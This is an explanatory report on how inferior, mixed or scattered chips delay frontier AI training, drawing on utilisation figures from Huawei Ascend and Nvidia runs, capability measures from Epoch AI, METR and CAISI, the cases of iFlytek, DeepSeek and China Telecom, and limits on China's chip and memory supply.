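# How much inferior, mixed or scattered hardware delays frontier AI

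## What compute does in AI development, and how it can fall short

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their day, and developers need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to make them. Compute is the computing power these chips supply. Some developers have hardware handicaps. They may be able to get only weaker chips than the leaders have, run a mixture of makes, have their chips in buildings hundreds of kilometres apart, or have too few chips of any kind. A handicap can make a developer reach a given level of capability later, or it can merely make the developer pay more to get there on time, and the two are easy to confuse.

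Developers build a large language model in stages, starting with pre-training. The model begins as billions of random numbers, called parameters. Software has it predict each fragment of an enormous quantity of text and code from the fragments before it, and after every batch adjusts the parameters slightly so that they would have predicted better. Thousands of chips share the work of each batch and must combine their adjustments before the next one starts, so they constantly exchange data over the interconnect, the links between them.

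Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's reporting, credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear. Customers and the developer's own staff then use the model, a stage called inference. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, since much of its compute goes to generating the attempts.

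### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Analysts use Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as a yardstick. Its peak speed is 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second with 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and results of AI development. With the more precise 16-bit numbers that many training runs use, the peak is half that.

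No training run gets near the peak. Data arrive late from memory or from another chip, and meanwhile the arithmetic units sit idle. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run actually uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed and a slower interconnect. For reinforcement learning they assume less, 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which gives some idea of how little outsiders know about this. They convert FLOP into money as follows:

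cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.1 million chip-hours on H800s at 25% utilisation. That costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour, and 2,000 chips would finish the run in 23 days.

To add up fleets of unlike chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and one Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100. This measure leaves out memory, interconnect and software, which largely determine utilisation, so a fleet of chips that are weak in these areas may do much less training than its count suggests.

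Researchers also find better methods over time, which raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If new methods make each FLOP three times as productive, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24, counted in FLOP of the old method. Comparing models by raw FLOP can therefore mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) was stronger than its GPT-4.5 but took less training compute. Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's habit of using about 100 times more training compute with each numbered generation.

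### Where the compute goes

R&D compute covers experiments, final training runs and, increasingly, AI agents that do research, but not serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, based on projections the press reported late that year.

AI companies use most of their R&D compute to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release, rather than for the final training runs that produce named models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. They made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, with 22.6% going to final runs, and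 Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3% going to final runs. These percentages are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs and waiting. The MiniMax percentage also depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

A follower can learn from the leader what works and skip much of the search, so final runs should take up a larger share of its compute than of the leader's. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. The figures do make it plausible that a developer short of compute can often still complete a final run, because that run uses little compute compared with the rest of development, and that it cuts experiments instead.

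### Four ways of falling short

Weaker chips are mainly a Chinese problem, because US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. A 2025 RAND commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then China's leading chip. The larger cluster would draw more power, and engineers would find it harder to divide work among the chips, using software less mature than Nvidia's. Chinese developers are also short of chips overall. Z.ai's R&D compute budget was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, although Z.ai's figure excludes servers it owns.

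Anthropic is the clearest case of mixed chips. Its fleet contains Nvidia chips, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, and Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 used about half of the fleet's power at the end of 2025. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so a mixed fleet clearly doesn't keep a developer from the frontier. The loss of compute is also modest on paper. Trainium2 supplies about 0.77 times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as the rest of the fleet, and raising its share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total by only 15%, from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 1.11 million. A developer like Anthropic can run each job on one kind of chip. Mixing hurts more when a single training run has to use several kinds, because the fast chips then sit idle until the slow ones finish.

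Large US companies spread their chips across several sites because no single site has enough electricity. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, about triple the year before. Few local grids can keep up with that growth. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held some 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of Anthropic's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud providers, so their chips are wherever those providers found land and power.

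Volunteer networks have all these problems at once. Individuals and small firms train a model together using whatever chips they own, and they connect over the internet, which is far slower than the links inside a data centre.

### Cost or delay

A weaker chip does not by itself make anyone late. Go back to the run of 10^24 FLOP and suppose that a poor interconnect halves its utilisation, to 12.5%. The run now needs about 2.2 million chip-hours and costs $4.5 million. A developer with 4,000 chips still finishes in 23 days, while one that cannot get more than 2,000 takes 47. (The sum flatters the larger cluster a little, since 4,000 chips rarely work together as smoothly as 2,000.)

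So inferior, mixed or scattered hardware causes delay only when the developer cannot get enough extra chips, power or engineers in time to compensate. Otherwise, it only raises costs. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. By that analogy, a firm with slow machines can still deliver an order on time by running more of them, at a higher cost per piece. But if nobody will sell it more machines this year, the order will be late whatever the firm is willing to pay.

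In practice, higher costs can also cause delay. A developer on a fixed budget whose compute bill doubles has to find the extra money first. A developer with few chips can still release its flagship model on schedule by putting most of them on one final run, which is roughly why RAND expects export controls to hurt a country's whole AI industry more than any individual run. But that leaves fewer chips for experiments, and the effect shows only in the next model or the one after.

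### Measuring capability over time

Measuring delay requires a way to judge when two models are equally capable. The delay is then the time between the leader reaching a given level of capability and the follower reaching it. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a score, works poorly for this because the best models soon score near 100%, and their scores no longer distinguish them.

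The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round the problem by stitching many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI took the statistics from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score on it is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the shallow one and 25% on the steep one; a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, which makes it convenient for studying how compute affects release dates.

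Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the same approach on a different scale. The index may understate the gap with China. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of such open-weight models tune harder for benchmarks.

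METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

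The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than the humans did. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do any two hours of office work, because the tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR likens its human testers to new hires who do not yet know the project. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that the new suite contains far longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score.

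The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also uses item response theory, in a simpler form. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), tasks differ in difficulty but share one slope, so the chance of success depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance. CAISI runs the tests itself, keeps some of them private, and limits how much text a model may process on its long agent tasks, so that a developer cannot raise its score on those tasks by running the model for longer.

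CAISI's mix of tests changes between reports, so scores from different reports are not exactly comparable. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The GLM-5.2 report, two months later, lists no test of abstract reasoning. When CAISI later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, it relied on a single cybersecurity benchmark of 41 tasks and reported a wider margin of error.

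Whether the points on any of these scales are evenly spaced matters little for measuring a lag. If a follower today matches what the leader could do last March, that is true however the scale is stretched. Spacing matters when no model sits at exactly the right level and analysts read the date off a fitted line, as CAISI does with straight lines through each country's record-setting models. It matters much more for comparisons of speed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. If a follower goes from 3 minutes to 30 in the year the leader goes from 30 minutes to five hours, both have made a tenfold gain, but the follower's was much easier to make.

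## Training on weaker or mixed chips

A training run lasts as long as its chips need to get through the arithmetic:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation)

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them at 35% utilisation would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the earlier example, in about 33 days. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 0.76 times the peak speed. If its utilisation is 25%, 100,000 of them would take about 61 days, and finishing in 33 days would take about 184,000.

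The peak speeds come from spec sheets, but the two utilisation figures are assumptions. They account for slightly more of the difference than the peak speeds do, so the utilisation developers actually achieve matters.

### Utilisation in published runs

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's own engineers, gives the most useful figure for Ascend chips. It reports training a model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them at 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% on about 4,000. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that splits much of a model into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text.) In June 2026 a team in Shenzhen got above 30% on Ascend 910Cs while refining a finished DeepSeek model, according to 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia B300s,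 a 2025 chip, and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart.

A B300 has three times the peak speed of an Ascend 910C and does about twice the work, despite its lower utilisation. Utilisation is a share of each chip's own peak, and a strong chip is harder to keep busy. A B300 at 21% of its 2,250 trillion FLOP per second delivers about 470 trillion, while a 910C at 30% of its 752 trillion delivers about 226 trillion.

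Teams also calculate utilization differently. The Beam team leaves out the core of the attention calculation (the step that relates each fragment of text to earlier ones), which is about 2% of the total. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes a system for training on Huawei's linked machines, includes attention and divides by a peak of about 353 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The usual figure for a 910C is 752 trillion, but a 910C is a package of two dies, or pieces of silicon, so the paper probably counts each die as a chip. Half of 752 is 376, and dividing by 353 instead makes the same run's utilization look 6.5% higher. A gap of two or three points between two teams' figures may therefore come only from how they calculate them.

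China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that also develops AI, measured its speed against Nvidia's. Its engineers trained a model on 8,192 910Cs. They say they got 60% of what the same amount of Nvidia compute would deliver at the start, and 93% after tuning, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. Putting all these figures into the formula gives the following for the run of 10^26 FLOP:

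| Chip and utilisation | Basis | Days on 100,000 chips | Chips needed for 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 35% | assumption | 33 | 100,000 |
| 910C, 18.9% | Huawei's Pangu run before tuning | 81 | 244,000 |
| 910C, 21% | 60% of the H100's 35% (China Telecom, at first) | 73 | 219,000 |
| 910C, 25% | assumption | 61 | 184,000 |
| 910C, 30% | Huawei's Pangu run after tuning | 51 | 154,000 |
| 910C, 33% | 93% of the H100's 35% (China Telecom, tuned) | 47 | 141,000 |

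The Ascend rows apply results from clusters of 4,000 to 8,000 chips to clusters of 100,000 or more, which probably overstates Ascend's performance. With equal numbers of chips, the run takes 1.4 to 2.4 times as long on Ascend, and tuning makes more difference than the gap in peak speed.

The slowdown matters more for longer runs. A run that would take three months on H100s would take about four months on well-tuned Ascends and more than seven on badly tuned ones. Developers rarely run training for more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because the hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime. A developer with badly tuned chips and no extra ones would probably train a smaller model.

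### What slows a weaker chip

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, collected the specifications of leading chips, and a later Epoch AI report on Huawei's plans has the speed of the links. The last two rows of this table divide each chip's bandwidth by its peak speed:

| | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Nvidia B200 (2024) | Ascend 910C (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
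| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 2,250 | 752 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 192 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Fast link to other chips, one way (TB/s) | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) per trillion FLOP/s | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Link speed (GB/s) per trillion FLOP/s | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Together, the chips need enough memory to hold the model's parameters and the intermediate results of each batch. When memory runs out, engineers discard some of those results and have the chips recompute them, which slows training. Bandwidth determines how long the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

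On paper, the 910C has more bandwidth per FLOP than either Nvidia chip. Yet the Pangu team describes Ascends as strong in arithmetic but weak in memory and link bandwidth, and China Telecom's engineers also complain of limited memory bandwidth. One reason may be that spec sheets list only the best case. China Telecom's team also points to an imbalance inside the chip. The 910C's circuits for multiplying large matrices are fast, but they have to wait for the slower circuits that handle the many smaller operations in between.

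Chips fall short of their peak speed even in pure matrix multiplication. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured 700 to 750 trillion FLOP per second on an H100, and DeepSeek's tests put the 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take this as 60% of the H100's peak, or 593 trillion. If DeepSeek instead compared measured speeds, the 910C reached only 420 to 450 trillion, and the 0.76 in the worked example is too high.

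Developers can recover some of the loss by shaping the model to suit the chip. Huawei's team simulated about 10,000 designs and chose a wide, shallow one with 61 layers. In the simulation, it trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical model with 66. China Telecom found that a 45-layer model was about 10% faster than a narrower 60-layer one of similar size. A wide, shallow model uses larger matrices, which the 910C handles well, and fewer of the small operations. The drawback is that the shape that trains fastest may not be the one that learns most per FLOP.

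Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, still has only about half the speed of an Nvidia H100 and a seventh that of a B300, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the Epoch AI report. Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because larger dies have more defects and the company now depends more on a Chinese manufacturer. The gap is smaller per dollar. At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for a B300, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia and about the same memory bandwidth. For a buyer who can get as many chips as it wants, the only disadvantage is a higher cost.

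Chip failures also delay synchronous training, where all the chips work in step, because one dead chip can stop the run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips has a failure about every five hours, one of 100,000 about every 26 minutes, and one of 184,000 about every 14 minutes. China Telecom's team once needed three hours to recover from a fault, which would leave a very large cluster at a standstill. They cut recovery to minutes and kept their cluster available more than 96% of the time. 量子位 compares this with about 90% for an early Llama model trained on some 16,000 Nvidia chips.

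Chips also depend on software that turns a model into instructions they can run. Nvidia's CUDA has had more than fifteen years of use and correction. Huawei's CANN is over a decade younger, and developers complain of frequent crashes and poor documentation. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an engineering team that needed twelve source-code patches just to run two finished models on 16 Huawei Ascend chips, and had to switch off several speed features to get correct answers. The team concluded that the hardware was capable and that the main burden was engineering time.

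### Why many weak chips lose more than a few strong ones

Under the formula, 184,000 weak chips fully replace 100,000 strong ones. The formula leaves out an overhead that rises with the number of chips, which Epoch AI estimated in its analysis of data movement.

Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP, but the chip moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. With d = 3,000, it does 2,000 FLOP for each number it moves. Splitting the matrices into blocks with d = 300 reduces that to 200. Spreading a run across more chips makes the blocks smaller, and below some size the arithmetic units sit idle until the next numbers arrive.

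Chips also have to send each other more data. Engineers can give each group of chips different text, so that the groups combine their adjustments once per batch. They can also give each group different layers or experts, or split the individual matrix multiplications. Splitting the multiplications forces an exchange after every one or two of them and is practical only over the fastest links. Large runs combine these methods because each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it splits the work. Falcon-180B's training run, for instance, split the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 chips.

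Epoch AI estimates that a three-month run stays efficient up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond that, utilisation falls, though a developer willing to pay for idle chips can keep going. A hard limit, the latency wall, comes at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A model with N parameters needs about 20N tokens (fragments of text), so with batches of B tokens it takes 20N ÷ B steps. In each step at least four rounds of messages per layer have to follow one another. If the model has L layers, a round takes s seconds and the run may last t seconds, then

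N ≤ (t × B) ÷ (80 × L × s)

With three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per round, N is about 400 trillion parameters. Extra chips don't help, because they don't make messages arrive sooner.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is 200 times smaller than the run at which efficiency starts to fall, so on this model data movement should reduce the efficiency of the extra 84,000 Ascends only slightly. That threshold depends on a chip's bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. The H100 reaches it at a smaller scale than the slower A100 because memory and link bandwidth improved less than arithmetic speed. As a rough guide, three 910Cs replace one B200, and splitting a block of work into three lowers the FLOP per number moved by a factor of about 1.4, the cube root of three. The 910C has about 1.2 times the B200's memory bandwidth per FLOP and 1.3 times its link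 bandwidth per FLOP, which makes up for most of that reduction.

The estimate is uncertain. If developers can enlarge batches faster than Epoch AI assumed, as one study it cites suggests, efficient training extends to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

### Huawei's large linked groups

The 910C's good link speed applies only within a group of chips joined by fast links, and data leaving the group travel over a slower network. Nvidia's current system joins 72 chips in one rack, and its chips send data outside the rack at a ninth of the speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, and each chip can send data anywhere in the group at 0.4 terabytes per second. On paper the system offers about 290 quadrillion FLOP per second, against 160 quadrillion for 72 B200s, so the group is stronger although each chip is much weaker. It also uses significantly more power.

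Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will link 8,192 chips. Some parts of it will be much better connected than others, although Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, called such a cluster "a single logical machine" (Fortune, 2025). Huawei can't give every pair of chips full speed at this size, so it uses layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the whole system. Chips in the same rack communicate quickly, while data for a distant chip pass through shared links that may be congested. The advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and delivery at that rate isn't guaranteed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to determine how well this works.

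The design suits some kinds of model more than others. If engineers spread a model's experts over many chips, each chip holds and runs fewer of them, and the messages between chips are tiny. Huawei reports that 96% of them are two bytes. The rate at which a chip can send and receive messages then matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

China Telecom's engineers spread the model's parameters across all the chips in each group and gathered each layer's parameters when needed. Each group kept a full copy of the model and exchanged updates with the other groups once per step. This replaced the usual pipeline, in which one set of chips computes the first layers while the next set waits, and made training 16.1% faster.

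### Mixing several kinds of chip in one run

Engineers can keep the fast chips in a mixed run from waiting by giving the slow ones less work. But they need to know how much slower those chips are, which spec sheets predict poorly.

*MemX* (2026) gives an example of two chips, X and Y, from different vendors. X's peak speed is only 1.17 times Y's, but it trains about 1.9 times as fast because its software is better. Splitting the work equally would waste nearly a third of the pair's combined training speed, and splitting it in proportion to peak speed would still waste a quarter.

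A chip may have too little memory for the share of the model that suits its speed. X has 32 GB and Y has 64 GB. If the model is divided into 32 slices, splitting them by speed would give 21 to X and 11 to Y, but X's memory can hold only 8. Y has to take the other 24, so each step takes more than twice as long as it would with the split by speed, and X is idle for four-fifths of the time.

Mixing chip generations from one vendor is easier because they share software, but the same load and memory problems arise. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) handles them by letting unequal groups of chips take different numbers of layers.

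Exchanging data between chips from different vendors is also difficult, because each vendor supplies its own communication software. The simplest solution is to send data through the host computer's memory, but this is slow. Connecting the chips directly is faster but requires software written for each pair of vendors. Adding up the chips' adjustments is especially awkward, according to *HetCCL* (2026), because each vendor's chips need different programs to do it. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a direct connection and reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by frontier standards.

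*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which used 1,024 chips of four kinds to train a model of 100 billion parameters. The mixture did better than the sum of its parts, and beat training on a single kind of chip by up to 16.37%. This is plausible when the chips have opposite weaknesses. One kind had 96 GB of memory and a peak of 182 trillion FLOP per second, while another had 32 GB and 512 trillion FLOP per second, so a planner could give each the part of the model that suited it.

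The team also had to check that the chips gave nearly the same results, because chips from different vendors add numbers in different orders and so make different rounding errors. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each kind of chip and compared its prediction errors with those from an Nvidia A100, accepting an average difference below 1.5%. All four passed, with differences of 0.4% to 1.2%.

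A mixed cluster needn't be slow once the engineering is done, at least at the scale of a thousand chips. For large developers like Anthropic, it is easier to give each job to one kind of chip. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, have planned to train on Nvidia chips and serve users with Huawei's. Developers then have to port their software to each additional chip family, but no chip has to wait for one of another make. Shared software is also reducing the porting work. According to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has a system that can adapt a new model to 12 different chips within a day.

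### Training runs on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have mostly avoided training on domestic chips while they could get Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. As late as June 2026, Shen reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

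iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, had no choice. The US put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, and it can't buy advanced American chips. In 2025 its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that domestic chips added three months to the development of a model, as Jiang, in *Tech war*, reported. Liu attributed this to the extra computing that iFlytek needed without Nvidia's chips and mature software. The company had meanwhile raised the training efficiency of Huawei's 910B, the chip before the 910C, from 25% to 73% of that of the A800, Nvidia's version of the A100 for China. The figures fit together. A job that takes one month on A800s takes four at 25%, which is three months late, and about six weeks at 73%. Most of the three months, then, looks like a temporary loss.

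iFlytek later announced better numbers still. Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) gives over 93% of foreign competitors' efficiency for training a mixture-of-experts model. For the same model, Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* has a rise from 25% to 84%, but in "reasoning efficiency", so the two may not measure the same thing. These are launch-day figures from the company itself, and the improvement is easier to believe than the exact values.

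DeepSeek's attempt went worse. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to move from Nvidia to Ascend, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek then failed to complete a successful training run for its next model, R2, even with Huawei engineers on site. This was the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), and it still wasn't out in mid-August. SiliconANGLE (2025) relays complaints about unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software.

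After its training runs on Ascend chips failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving the model. The failure delayed it by at least three months, which DeepSeek could have avoided by staying with Nvidia from the start. Because no run succeeded, the episode provides no measurement of sustained training speed on Ascends.

Huawei has had an easier time because it makes the chips. Its rise from 18.9% to 30.0% took many fixes, including separating traffic within a machine from traffic between machines, overlapping communication with arithmetic, and moving experts between chips when some were overloaded. Much of this work carried over to the next project, a smaller model. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that the same methods raised its utilisation by 35% relative to the starting point. Once a developer has made such fixes, they speed up later models too.

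A Shenzhen team from Huawei, two research institutes and a university post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all of its parameters, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. This shows that a third party can train a model of this size on Ascends at a decent speed. But post-training starts from a model that already works and usually takes much less compute, so the achievement is more limited than the headlines suggest. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on the project, also covers further training of the smaller V4-Flash on documents about business planning problems. The engineers set up the same recipe in two software packages to compare results.

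Pre-training runs have since become larger. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished the full training of its LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic chips, and ByteDance has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, according to Chi and Xu. A year earlier, Huawei's disclosed runs had used only several thousand chips. Scale is no longer the obstacle it was in 2025, though a finished run doesn't show how much time or money the developer lost.

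China Telecom's case is the best documented. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the model, Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. It ranked third in both coding and agent tasks on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, so training on Ascend chips did not obviously harm its quality. If the 93% figure is right, the lasting loss at this size is about 7% compared with an equal amount of Nvidia compute. The chip's lower peak speed adds to this loss, but more chips can make up for both.

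The one-time work of switching chips is harder to see, and some of it has to be repeated. The engineers told 量子位 that nearly all academic know-how is based on CUDA, so they had to reproduce every step themselves when they moved to Chinese software. They are now training a trillion-parameter model and have found problems that were invisible at 285 billion. At one point the larger model had a lower training error than the smaller one but scored worse on tests. The model's calculations in training differed slightly from those in use, a mismatch that the smaller model had tolerated. The engineers fixed it layer by layer until the two sets of calculations agreed to within 8 × 10^-8. Data that had been harmless before also made the training error spike. Huawei's next systems will change the chip, its memory and the layout of the linked groups of chips all at once, so developers will probably have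 to repeat part of this tuning.

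## Total chip supply, and when money stops buying more

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. A cluster of 184,000 Ascends, built as a substitute for 100,000 H100s, would use almost a quarter of that year's production. A single developer can still get more chips by outbidding others, but once the factories reach their limit, this only takes chips from other developers and doesn't increase the country's total supply.

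### What limits production in China

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. US export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China, so SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two to one through 2030.

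Yield, the share of chips that work, is also a problem. In the simplest model, defects land at random on the wafer, and one defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At an illustrative rate of 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 14% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with about 30% of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would yield about 3.7 times as many working ones. Each has only 60% of the area, but Huawei would still get more than twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

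Memory is the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Ascends, it would make tens of millions of dies a year, far more than Huawei can equip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor, which gives them a very wide connection to it. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

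After that, Huawei depends on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. CXMT was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Huawei also must share this supply with Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers.

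### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Because memory is the bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column here converts those numbers into H100-equivalents:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
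| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

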